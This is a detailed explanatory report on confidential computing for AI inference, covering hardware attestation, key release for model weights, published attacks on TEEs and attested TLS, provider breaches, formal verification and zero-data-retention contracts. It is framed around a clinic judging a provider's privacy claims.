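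Large models are harder to check because they run on many GPUs at once. One request to Intel's service can cover up to eight GPUs, and the response has an entry for each and an overall pass or fail for the GPUs in that request. If the model also uses a ninth, the clinic depends on the approved software to check that GPU before sending it any data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper excludes the security of the links between accelerators, so the clinic should ask the provider how many GPUs serve its requests and whether the traffic between them is encrypted.

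### Who does the checking

The clinic can verify the reports itself or leave some or all of that work to others. Cohere uses two arrangements, depending on the processor.

On AMD machines, the proxy, a program at the customer's end, checks the processor's report itself and sends the GPU's report to NVIDIA's verification service, which compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. This is the background-check model from RFC 9334. NVIDIA is the only outside verifier, but the proxy is Cohere's software, so a clinic that wants a check independent of its supplier must have someone inspect the proxy or write a replacement.

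On Intel machines, the server sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, a service that Intel runs. If everything matches, the service issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes, and the proxy checks the token. This arrangement is called the passport model. The clinic already has to trust Intel for the chip, so letting Intel check the evidence adds only the risk that someone tampers with the checking service. To address that risk, Intel lets a customer submit a token and receive proof that every part of the service that issued it ran unmodified code inside Intel's own TEEs. Because the proof relies on those TEEs, it guards against a rogue employee but not against a flaw in the TEEs themselves.

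A token from Intel shows that the machine matched a named policy, and Cohere supplies the list of approved software in that policy. The clinic's client should therefore check both Intel's signature and the policy name in the token.

The provider can also check the attestation and show the customer the result. Cohere's web application displays a badge for each deployment that has passed. The badge helps staff notice a fault, but customers can't rely on it to detect misconduct by Cohere itself, because Cohere controls the page. A provider can safely help in other ways. In the *OpenPcc* design, the gateway saves time by storing signed tokens and handing them to clients, but each client still verifies the signature and the key.

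Outside verifiers can also fail. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token for a combined check. A careful client would then send no data, and the clinic would get no summaries. A TEE does not guarantee availability. Intel offers a local verifier that works without a live call to NVIDIA's checking service, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

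### Where the reference values come from

A measurement is useful only if the clinic knows the expected value and what the measured software does. NVIDIA publishes signed reference values for its GPU firmware and drivers. The values for the software that reads the note come from the provider, the party the clinic wanted to check.

If the provider publishes only the expected measurement, the approved program could still copy every note. Publishing the program too is better, because experts can then analyze it. Better still is to publish the source code, the readable text that programmers write, with a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who follows the build instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ slightly each time because they include things like the date, so their hashes differ too. With a reproducible build, an expert can read the source, build it,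 compute the measurement and compare it with the one the chip signed, without relying on the provider's word at any step.

If the provider publishes only on a website, it could show the clinic one version and everyone else another. A transparency log, a public record to which the operator can only add entries, addresses this. The operator regularly signs a hash of all the entries so far, and anyone who has kept an earlier hash can check that no entries have since been changed or removed. If a client accepts only logged software, the provider has to log any special version it wants to run, and outsiders can find it there.

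Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known service built this way. It runs the larger models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes its servers' complete software packages, called images, in a transparency log. Apple has published only part of the source code and build process, so outsiders can examine the software but can't rebuild it. Requests also travel through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so someone who broke into one of Apple's servers would not know whose requests it was handling. The relay would help the clinic less, because a patient note usually names the patient.

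The weak point in Apple's design is that only Apple vouches for the hardware. It makes the chips, runs the servers and operates the authority that certifies them. Someone with enough power inside Apple could in principle certify a false server without an outside party's signature. A provider that uses chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can't do this alone. Apple's publication practices are therefore stronger evidence than its certificates.

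The paper rates six earlier designs against seven criteria and concludes that only its own system fully meets them all, which is a reason for some caution about its ratings. The ratings are also inconsistent with the text. For example, the table lists Google's Private AI Compute as having a root of trust separate from the operator, but the text describes Google as running both the service and the root of trust.

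Cohere signs each list of approved measurements and records the signature in Rekor, a public log for software releases. According to Cohere's documentation, the code inside the TEE is open source and anyone can rebuild it. But when the service launched on 16 September 2026, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere was still planning to publish the full serving software. To check whether the code can now be rebuilt, the clinic can ask an expert to build the current version and compare its measurement with the approved one.

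Publishing software helps only if someone reviews it. Miller looked at several smaller companies that sell private inference, including NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, and found that their software had received one professional audit, in 2025, of an open-source component they share. Volunteers do much of the other reviewing. One company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service has reviewed every image NEAR AI has released since July 2026, dozens in all. A clinic can't review the software itself, but it can ask the provider who has reviewed it and which version they reviewed.

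Every update changes the measurement, so last month's review may not apply today. Cohere's proxy downloads new lists of approved software and installs any that carry a valid signature. A clinic that accepts this trusts each release as Cohere publishes it and can examine the log afterwards. The clinic could instead hold back releases until someone has reviewed them, but it might lose service when the provider retires the old version. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges.

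### What the protection costs

*OpenPcc* measured the overhead of the whole procedure on one server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, running Llama-3 8B, a small open model. It tested 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, and compared the results with those of the same serving software with the hardware protections turned off.

The time before the first word of an answer rose by a median of 6.73%. The increase was below 10% in 11 of the 16 combinations and reached 28.9% for a single very short prompt, where the model had little work to do and fixed overhead made up a larger share of the wait. Text generation speed fell by a median of 3.78%.

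Collecting the evidence and having Intel and NVIDIA check it took about two seconds, far longer than any other step in the security procedure. The client's own checks took 1.53 milliseconds. Since one token can serve many requests, the average cost per request, in milliseconds, is

2,032 / N + 1.53

where N is the number of requests that share a token. With 100 requests the average is about 22 milliseconds, and with 1,000 it is under 4. A doctor who sends one note every ten minutes would wait the full two seconds each time, if nobody else's requests had kept a token fresh. The clinic's contract allows 20 seconds for an answer, so even that would be tolerable.

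These figures are encouraging, but they come from a small test. The client, gateway and model all ran on the same physical machine, so the requests crossed no real network. The model fitted on one GPU, whereas the largest models, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, need many. The test did not measure the overhead of protecting traffic between GPUs.

The alternative is to compute on encrypted data without decrypting them, which would remove the need to trust a chip. The paper cites one such system, THOR, which produces about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a 300-token summary would take 25 minutes, compared with about 12 seconds on the H100 server at the slowest speed in the test. For now, a clinic that wants to hide its notes from the provider while a large model processes them has to rely on hardware.

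### Releasing keys only to attested machines

So far the clinic has been protecting its notes from the provider. A company that owns a model faces a similar problem when someone else runs it, because whoever holds the weights can copy them. Attestation-gated key release addresses this. The owner encrypts the weights and lets a machine have the key only after the machine has proved what software it runs. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by a company that sells such a system, describes the steps:

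1. The owner encrypts the weights and can then store them anywhere, even on the customer's own disks.
2. The owner gives the key to a key broker, a program that runs in its own TEE, along with a policy that names the software allowed to use it.
3. The machine that will run the model fetches the encrypted weights and sends the broker its attestation.
4. If the attestation satisfies the policy, the broker releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

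Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that a system can keep a private model or private data locked until the attestation succeeds. The clinic could store encrypted old letters with the provider, keep control of the key, and let a broker release the key only to software the clinic has approved.

Confidential AI describes a problem that also affects ordinary requests. The processor measures what loads when the machine starts, but many companies run Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs on a large group of machines, and those programs load after the measurement. Two different programs on one machine then have the same attestation, and a broker that checked only the measurement would give either one the other's key. Confidential AI therefore gives each program its own identity, and its broker refuses the key to a different program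 or to the right program started with different settings. The clinic should ask its provider whether the attestation identifies the program that reads the notes, or only the machine and its system software.

Owners of valuable models have a strong reason to adopt key release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that sets five levels of security for model weights. For the top two levels, which are meant to withstand the most capable state-backed thieves, the report strongly recommends confidential computing when it is available. Under that recommendation, the key is generated and kept inside the TEE, and the code is audited and signed.

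In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release. A model's owner uses it to state the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt the model, and can withdraw access if those conditions change. The exchange with the key broker resembles the one for a prompt. The machine requests a single-use challenge, then returns an attestation that binds the challenge to the software measurement and a key for the delivery. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness before releasing anything.

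OPAQUE reports that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that the demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Its test suite has 91 checks, which also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Anyone can repeat the checks to confirm that the logic works as written. But a supplier that passes all 91 has shown nothing about its own hardware, so the customer should ask for a run on the machines that will hold the model.

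### What customers can use in December 2026

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as already running private AI services of this kind. Meta's is WhatsApp's Private Processing. According to the essay, users must still trust the hardware maker, the companies that operate the network relays and the systems that watch for abuse. These services support the companies' own products, so the clinic's reseller could not build on them. The table compares Apple's service with the two designs that use chips anyone can buy.

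| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Cohere Model Vault, encrypted tier | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | In use for Apple Intelligence | On sale since September 2026 | Research prototype |
| Hardware | Apple's own chips | Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs | Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU |
| Who vouches for the hardware | Apple | The chip makers | The chip makers |
| What outsiders can inspect | All published images, part of the source | Source, builds and logged policies, according to Cohere | Source and builds |

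The clinic could buy only one of the three, Cohere's, which Kerner reports costs no more than the standard version of Model Vault. But it runs Cohere's models, and the reseller promised the clinic a different one. A clinic that wants this level of protection with a model from Anthropic or OpenAI has fewer options.

Anthropic published a white paper with Pattern Labs in June 2025. It sets out design principles and risks for systems that protect prompts, weights or both, but does not describe a service that customers can use. The paper treats as optional a feature that lets customers verify which software reads their data and where the data go. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that without this feature, customers have to trust the model's owner as well as the company that hosts the machines. Such a system could keep the clinic's notes from the cloud host, but the clinic would have only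 Anthropic's word that Anthropic can't read them. The clinic's first claim also covers the provider's staff, so the clinic would need the optional feature.

Anthropic takes a different approach in its recent products. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's own keys, and sends warnings from automated monitoring directly to the customer. This gives the customer control over the stored copy, but does not by itself show who can read a prompt while the model is processing it.

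OpenAI's Private Safety Processing checks for misuse across a customer's requests without OpenAI keeping the content. OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while its existing checks for customers with zero data retention examine each interaction separately. In the new system, the data stay on the customer's machines or are held by OpenAI, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives what Axios describes as a narrowly defined safety signal, without the prompts or answers behind it. OpenAI promised a white paper on the system for September, and Miller links to one that appeared before the November test.

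The signal is an approved way for information to leave the protected machine, so the attestation's measurements will match whether it carries one bit or a whole paragraph. The clinic needs someone to read the code or the specification to find out which. A note about a patient who took an overdose might well set off a safety filter, and the clinic should know exactly what OpenAI would then receive.

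Private Inference, the other half, runs the model itself in attested hardware. OpenAI introduced it on 29 September 2026 as part of a wider privacy programme, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun testing it. OpenAI's product page lists it as an alpha, an early test version, and gives no price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, adds that OpenAI is still building up the hardware for a wider release and has set no date for one. Businesses can register their interest through a form. If the clinic's reseller already advertises private inference on OpenAI's models, the clinic should ask whether the reseller is one of the test customers and whether the clinic's own client software can check the attestation.

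## Why a valid hardware attestation can mislead

A clinic can carry out every check in that procedure and still send a note to someone who can read it. A valid report shows that a genuine chip signed a particular measurement. To conclude that nobody else can read the notes, the clinic must also make the assumptions below. Researchers or attackers have found cases in which each of these failed, except the last.

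| Assumption | What the clinic loses if it is false | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement covers everything that can change the program, and the report is current | Knowledge of which software is running | Measure or validate every input, and put a fresh value in each report |
| The machine that produced the report is at the other end of the connection | Confidentiality against an interceptor | Tie the report to the connection's own keys |
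| The approved software has no exploitable flaw, and its protections are on | Confidentiality against intruders | Fix the software and stop accepting the old version |
| The chip keeps out whoever controls the server's software | Confidentiality against the host, and trust in the measurement | Require the fixed firmware |
| Nobody tampers with the hardware | The same | Evidence of where the machine stands and who guards it |
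| The approved code does what the customer expects | The right model and settings, or the deletion of notes | Check the model and settings, and prove properties of the code |
| Nobody can forge the signatures | Everything above | Move to stronger signatures |

### Unmeasured inputs and old reports

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features, such as message summaries, on servers designed to hide messages even from Meta, WhatsApp's owner. It uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, as a service for the clinic might. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. It describes four findings in which an attacker could have defeated the protection while the attestation stayed valid.

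The server loaded some of its settings from files after the chip had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one of those settings to load extra code that copied every message to another server, without changing the measurement. Meta now restricts which characters these settings can contain and rejects settings it knows to be dangerous.

The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server, supplies these tables. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a nonexistent device and used it to reach memory that held messages or keys. Meta's servers now verify signatures on the tables at startup, and any tampering changes the measurement.

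The third finding was that Meta's client took the firmware version number from the attestation report, where the firmware itself had supplied it. An attacker with old, compromised firmware could have made it report a newer version. The client now checks the number against a certificate signed by AMD and rejects any version below a minimum set in WhatsApp's source code.

Meta's attestation reports contained no timestamp and no random value from the client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and connection keys, set up a false server anywhere and shown users the same report indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the report.

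Before the launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It left the other eight open, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to the idea of a TEE, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Negative testing, which checks whether a system rejects hostile or malformed input, would have caught many of the flaws. The clinic can ask its provider for a similar audit and should start with its list of unresolved issues.

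### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Meta's random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but the attacker can still relay a new one. In a relay attack, the client unknowingly connects to the attacker's server. The attacker passes the client's challenge to a genuine protected machine and returns the machine's report. The client accepts the report because it is authentic and only seconds old, then encrypts its data for the attacker.

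Many services try to prevent this with attested TLS. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins each connection with a handshake in which the two ends agree on keys. In the common form of attested TLS, the server sends its attestation report during the handshake, and one field of the report contains a value that should tie the report to that connection.

Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, analysed seven candidates for that value and found that all of them allowed relaying. Four are single items: a random number that the client sends as part of TLS, a separate random number for the attestation, a value that both ends derive early in the handshake, and the server's public key. The other three combine these items. Sardar used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for message sequences that would break a stated property.

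*Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft that Sardar and others submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists the affected products. Meta's system uses the client's TLS random number, the same one that fixed the replay problem. Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Cocos AI both combine the attestation number with the server's public key. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* reports Sardar's finding that none of these products achieves even the weakest level of binding between report and connection. Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without formal methods and missed the problem.

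The report's timing makes it hard to bind to the data sent over the connection. TLS derives the keys for application data only near the end of the handshake, so a report produced earlier can't contain a value that depends on them. The draft concludes that attestation during the handshake may never, on its own, bind the report strongly to that data.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that the better designs, which put something like the server's certificate in the attestation report, fail only if a secret leaks from the machine, which under its assumptions takes a physical attack. However, the IETF draft's September version says that attestation during the handshake fails in practice "even without physical access", and cites several published security advisories. One of them, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity,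 according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The assumptions in *TEE Anchor* look optimistic for a service with ordinary software bugs, because an intruder who runs code inside the protected machine might steal a key without touching the hardware.

One fix is to attest after the handshake, when both ends already have their keys, as Sardar proposes in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation* (2026). Trail of Bits had also recommended using a value derived from the record of the handshake, and pointed to an IETF proposal for doing so.

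Another repair uses a value that was not among the seven. During the handshake, the server picks a secret number y and sends the client a public share, Y = g^y, from which the two ends compute their keys. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which puts this value in the report:

b = H(server-role tag, group, Y)

Here H is a hash function, the tag marks the share as the server's, and the group is the mathematical setting that both ends use. The client computes the same hash from the share it received. If an attacker sent its own share, the two hashes differ. If the attacker forwarded the genuine share, the hashes match, but the attacker can't decrypt anything because it doesn't know y. TLSLatch must also attest a share only if it belongs to a live connection that ends inside the protected machine. Otherwise, an attacker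 could obtain a valid report for its own share.

These findings concern attested TLS. In the *OpenPcc* design, the client encrypts the note directly to the public key in the report, so an attacker who relays the report can't decrypt the note without the private key. The clinic should ask its provider which method it uses.

An attacker can also divert the connection to a compromised machine that runs the same approved software. The client may accept that machine because attestation identifies the software, not the machine's owner or location. *TEE Anchor* addresses this by having organisations vouch for which machines belong to them.

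The answer needs as much protection as the note. Miller describes a flaw at Venice, which resells private inference. The client sends a key for encrypting the answer, but the key is in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could have substituted another key and read the answers. The researcher KTibow reported the flaw in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's, had missed it.

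The clinic's reseller is in the same position as Venice. If the client put the return key inside the encrypted request, the reseller could not swap it.

### Approved software that lets an intruder in

Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker broke into NEAR AI, one of the smaller companies that sell private inference. NEAR AI runs its models with SGLang, an open-source inference engine. According to Miller, SGLang has an administrative function that can turn incoming data into running code, so it should be behind a password. NEAR AI had never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own software, let outside requests reach that function.

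NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those customers sent in confidential mode. The hardware had worked as designed. The approved software itself contained the flaw, so its measurement would have matched the reference value. A TEE keeps the operator and the host out of the machine's memory, but it does not protect against a vulnerability in the program that processes the requests.

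The intruder also moved to systems outside the TEE and downloaded account details for about 100 users. It reached 18 AI agents on an older deployment and retrieved data that included chat histories. A customer who had verified the attestation would have learned nothing about those systems.

Because the source code was public, outside reviewers nearly prevented the break-in. In August, teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, noticed that the administrative functions required no password. In September it noticed that only one piece of NEAR AI's software blocked outside access to those functions. But it missed both steps that the attacker later used. Its reviewers knew enough to raise an alarm but not enough to show that anyone could exploit the gap, as is common for volunteer auditors.

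NEAR AI fixed SGLang on all its servers and replaced its credentials. However, the old version still has a valid measurement, and a chip will still sign a report for it. The clinic's client must therefore also remove the old measurement from its list of approved software, or it would accept a server that still ran the flawed version.

At Phala, which also sells only TEE-based inference, the protection was partly switched off. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE's protection. Phala was apparently one of three providers that OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, dropped in November. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to Phala's preliminary report.

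Others had warned about the same chain of services. Miller mentions an earlier report by the developer Steve Phillips, who found Phala's customer traffic passing through software left in development bypass mode. In August, Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined the Phala gateway that serves Venice's customers and found several gaps:

- The gateway ran a development version of its system software.
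- It assembled its program each time it started, instead of loading a fixed file whose hash the chip would record.
- An administrator's login key might have been present, and the attestation did not reveal whether one was.
- The gateway recorded the result of checking the next machine, but on Venice's route a failed check did not stop the request.
- The measured claims did not cover the model's weights or the software that served it.

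Bednar still thinks that such a service gives customers far more evidence than a promise not to keep logs. This is fair, but only if the client refuses to send anything when a check fails. Before signing a contract, the clinic can test this by asking the provider for a test server with a development build and confirming that its client rejects the server.

### Faults that let the host past the chip

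Even flawless software relies on the processor to keep the host out. In November 2026, two research teams published ways to bypass this protection on AMD's server processors (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

Mior, an attack from ETH Zurich, interferes with the server as it starts, while AMD's security co-processor is filling in a table that lists the owner of each block of memory and the kinds of access allowed to it. The researchers left part of this table uninitialised, which let the hypervisor change the protections. They were then able to read and write the memory of a protected virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts.

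In another test, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The co-processor then signed reports that described the malicious machine as the harmless one. A client that compared the measurement with the correct reference value would have found a match.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and of the firmware that starts the server, plus a device such as a graphics card. The clinic's cloud host might have all three. The researchers tested Mior on only one processor, an EPYC 9135, and changed its start-up firmware for the tests. They think two earlier processor generations may also be affected.

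Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, exploits data that the processor leaves behind when the hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine whose software they had altered to pause while the key was in the right place. They say a real attacker could use a known technique to reach the same moment.

AMD already treats the start-up firmware as untrusted in its threat model, which describes the attackers a product should withstand, so Mior falls within what AMD promised to prevent. AMD lists security firmware for Mior and a processor update for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. It planned to give server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Server makers must pass these updates on and operators must install them, so some servers may still be exposed when the clinic sends its first note.

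The clinic should address these two flaws by setting the client's minimum firmware version to one that fixes both. Two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, corrupted the same table during start-up, so the clinic should expect to raise the minimum again. Its contract should set a deadline for the provider to install each fix.

### What someone can do with the server in front of them

Physical attacks are harder to fix because chip makers do not promise to stop them. The best-known attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker inserts between the processor and a memory module.

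| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | A board costing about $50, and a server with older DDR4 memory | Change which data the processor sees in memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access, administrator rights and second-hand laboratory equipment costing about $1,000 | Listen to traffic between the processor and DDR5 memory, and recover secrets from it |
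| DDRop (2026) | Control of the server's software, brief physical access and a board costing under $200 | Make the processor accept outdated data from DDR5 memory |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) links the problem to the shift from TEEs that protected small programs on personal computers to ones that protect whole virtual machines on servers. Chip makers altered the hardware substantially to allow this. One result is that the processor encrypts a server's memory but can't confirm that it holds the latest data, since old encrypted data still decrypt correctly.

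*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. The board silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the memory keeps an earlier value and the processor later reads it as current. Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google used this on an up-to-date Intel system to read a protected machine's memory and switch on debugging. They also overwrote the launch measurement, so a machine under the attacker's control could pass for a trusted one. They demonstrated reading memory and switching on debugging only in Intel's default memory-protection mode, so the clinic should ask which mode its provider uses.

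TEE.fail has also worked against complete services. CyberInsider reports that the researchers extracted keys and transaction data from BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, while it passed every attestation check. They also impersonated attested GPUs in dstack, Phala's open-source framework, and obtained unencrypted data.

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that such physical attacks are outside the scope of these protections, and AMD planned no fix. Trail of Bits also warns that AMD's threat model doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks. The chip makers' position is defensible, because protecting terabytes of memory against outdated data would reduce speed and take up space. But a customer who has heard that confidential computing protects data "even from the cloud provider" may not realise that the provider's staff can open the server.

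Defenders of the technology reply that this rarely matters in a well-run data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, which stop a stranger from walking in and attaching a board to the memory. Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for Ethereum, adds that a business renting from a large cloud company has a contract it can enforce in court.

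Both points are sound, but relying on them means the clinic must trust its host again. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* raises two objections. The first is that customers can't tell from an ordinary attestation where a server is. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, says, "We don't know where the hardware is." The second is that nobody knows whether a government could compel a cloud company to attack its own TEEs.

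Several designs would add the missing evidence. Rezabek (2026) proposes that the cloud provider certify which machines stand in its data centres. The customer would trust the provider to secure the machines physically and issue correct certificates, but would not have to trust it to leave alone the data that its software can reach. Microsoft and Google already offer partial evidence of this kind. Microsoft's attestation service checks a machine's evidence and issues a token, and Google signs certificates for the virtual security chips in its cloud. After the WhatsApp audit, Meta added controls on which processors its system could trust and began publishing the identities of authorised machines in external logs.

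The clinic's first claim is that nobody at the provider's cloud host can read the notes. A hardware attestation is evidence that the notes are protected from staff who work through software and from an outsider who has taken over the host's systems. It doesn't show that they are protected from a host willing to tamper with its own machines. For that, the clinic needs proof that the server is in a particular company's data centre, and an audit report that covers who can enter the building.

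### Approved code and unapproved behaviour

Even if nobody has tampered with anything and the software has no vulnerabilities, the clinic still has to know what the approved program does with a note. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) summarises an audit by Kang's group, *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, which examined six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring classes of failure.

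Verification sometimes passed even though the model was not the one the user expected. In other cases, nobody had checked the generation settings, or there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same computation. Each customer had valid evidence about some software, but it didn't show that the service had performed the computation they had approved.

A valid attestation doesn't by itself prove the clinic's second claim, that every answer comes from the named model. A program that loads whatever weights it finds on a disk has the same measurement whichever model is there. The provider could therefore load a smaller model without changing the attestation, unless the program checks a hash of the weights and rejects the wrong ones. Settings can matter as much as weights. A lower limit on answer length, for example, may cut off a summary before it reaches the patient's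 allergies. The clinic can ask for the signed evidence to include the hash of the weights and the settings, and use the separate tests for model substitution to check the answers themselves.

Kang points out that confidentiality can fail in the same way if the approved program returns the correct answer but also logs the prompt where the host can read it.

An expert can look for such behaviour if the code is public. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to get some of the same evidence when a company keeps its code secret. One TEE builds the program and certifies which source code it came from. Another runs automated audits on the same source code and certifies the results. A customer who checks both certificates knows that the running program came from code that passed the named audits, without seeing the code or the program.

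The prototype runs on Intel hardware and applies only one tool, Bandit, to Python code. Bandit looks for common security mistakes, so a program that keeps patient notes could still pass. Better audits inside the TEE would make the idea more useful, and Imamura lists AI code review and formal methods among the options. Both certificates depend on the hardware, so a successful attack on the chip could falsify them.

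### Proving what a program cannot do

An auditor who reads code or runs tests can examine only some of the ways a program might behave. With formal verification, people prove mathematically that a property, such as "this program never writes to a file", holds for every execution that their model of the program covers, including those triggered by attackers' requests that no tester would think of.

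Kang's group applied this to zero data retention in Confine, a project published in December 2026. Its two parts prove different things about different programs.

| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Program | An inference service designed for verification | The executable compiled from unmodified llama2.c, a small open-source inference engine |
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout |
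| What the proof covers | Correct inference, delivery of the answer to the right client, creation of worker programs, and reuse of private memory | The program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel |

While a language model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results in a memory area called the key-value cache. If a service reuses this area without fully clearing it, traces of one patient's record could affect the next customer's answer, even though every individual memory access was valid. Verity rules this out by proving that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the client that asked. This proof matters for both the confidentiality of the notes and the integrity of the summary.

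Bastion proves less about the answer, but works with an engine not written for the purpose. The proof holds for any weights in the supported layout, even if someone has tampered with the model to make it misbehave. It also doesn't establish whether the summaries are right. A company using Bastion would still have to show that any program reading from the private channel keeps no copy.

A customer can combine such a proof with attestation. The proof establishes how a specific program handles data, and the attestation identifies that program on the server and ties the program to an encryption key. The clinic's client software then accepts only measurements of programs that have a proof. If NEAR AI's inference engine had come with a proof that no request could make it run new code, the November attacker would have needed a different method.

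The main limit is model size: Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters and the Llama 2 model has 7 billion, far fewer than the largest hosted models. The engines that serve those hosted models are also much larger and change often, and each change could invalidate a proof. Confine's guarantees also depend on stated assumptions, so they can't compensate for a broken chip.

The clinic therefore can't expect a proof of this kind today for the model in its contract, but it could ask for one for the program that decrypts a note and passes it to the model. That program is far simpler than the engine that runs the model, and a proof that it writes nothing to disk would rule out one place where a copy could survive.

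### The signatures on the reports

All of this evidence depends on signatures that nobody can forge. Intel's and AMD's established server processors sign their reports with elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. NIST has published standards for post-quantum signatures, designed to withstand such computers.

Moving attestation to these standards means changing every link in the chain, including the maker's certificates, the verifier's tokens, the signed reference values and the transparency log. If one link keeps an algorithm that an attacker can break, the attacker can forge that link without breaking the others.

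A verification service can change its signature algorithm with a software update. Chips may be slower to change, because their makers build the signing secrets into them, and some older servers may need replacing. The clinic can ask its provider when each link will change, and make sure its own client can stop accepting an algorithm at short notice. It should also have an outside party timestamp the reports it has already filed, using a post-quantum signature. Once an algorithm is broken, anyone could forge a convincing report for a past request, and the clinic would need to show that its copy existed before the break.

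## Testing whether a provider keeps or leaks prompts

If the clinic can't get a service with hardware attestation, the provider will probably offer it zero data retention (ZDR) instead. Kang points out that ZDR is a policy and gives customers no evidence that the provider's software follows it. A customer can get some evidence by planting fake secrets in its prompts and watching whether anyone uses them. Dragos, a US cybersecurity company, did this with about two million prompts between July and November 2026, and found signs that thieves had broken into at least three inference providers.

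### What a ZDR promise leaves out

According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), ZDR means that a provider does not "routinely" store prompts and responses after processing a request. "Routinely" allows exceptions, so the clinic should check its contract for at least three.

One is abuse monitoring. A provider may keep requests that a misuse filter flags, or all requests for a fixed time, so that staff can investigate later. Anthropic's 30-day storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is an example.

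A legal hold, which is an instruction to preserve material that a court or investigator may need, can also oblige a provider to keep copies it would otherwise have deleted, such as flagged requests. The provider still can't hand over a note that it never stored.

The last is caching. Providers often keep a model's working memory of a prompt briefly to avoid reprocessing the same opening text. The contract should specify how long this memory lasts and whether different customers' requests can share it. Even brief storage can leak data. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) disclosed that a configuration mismatch had triggered a bug in the SGLang inference engine and exposed cached data across requests.

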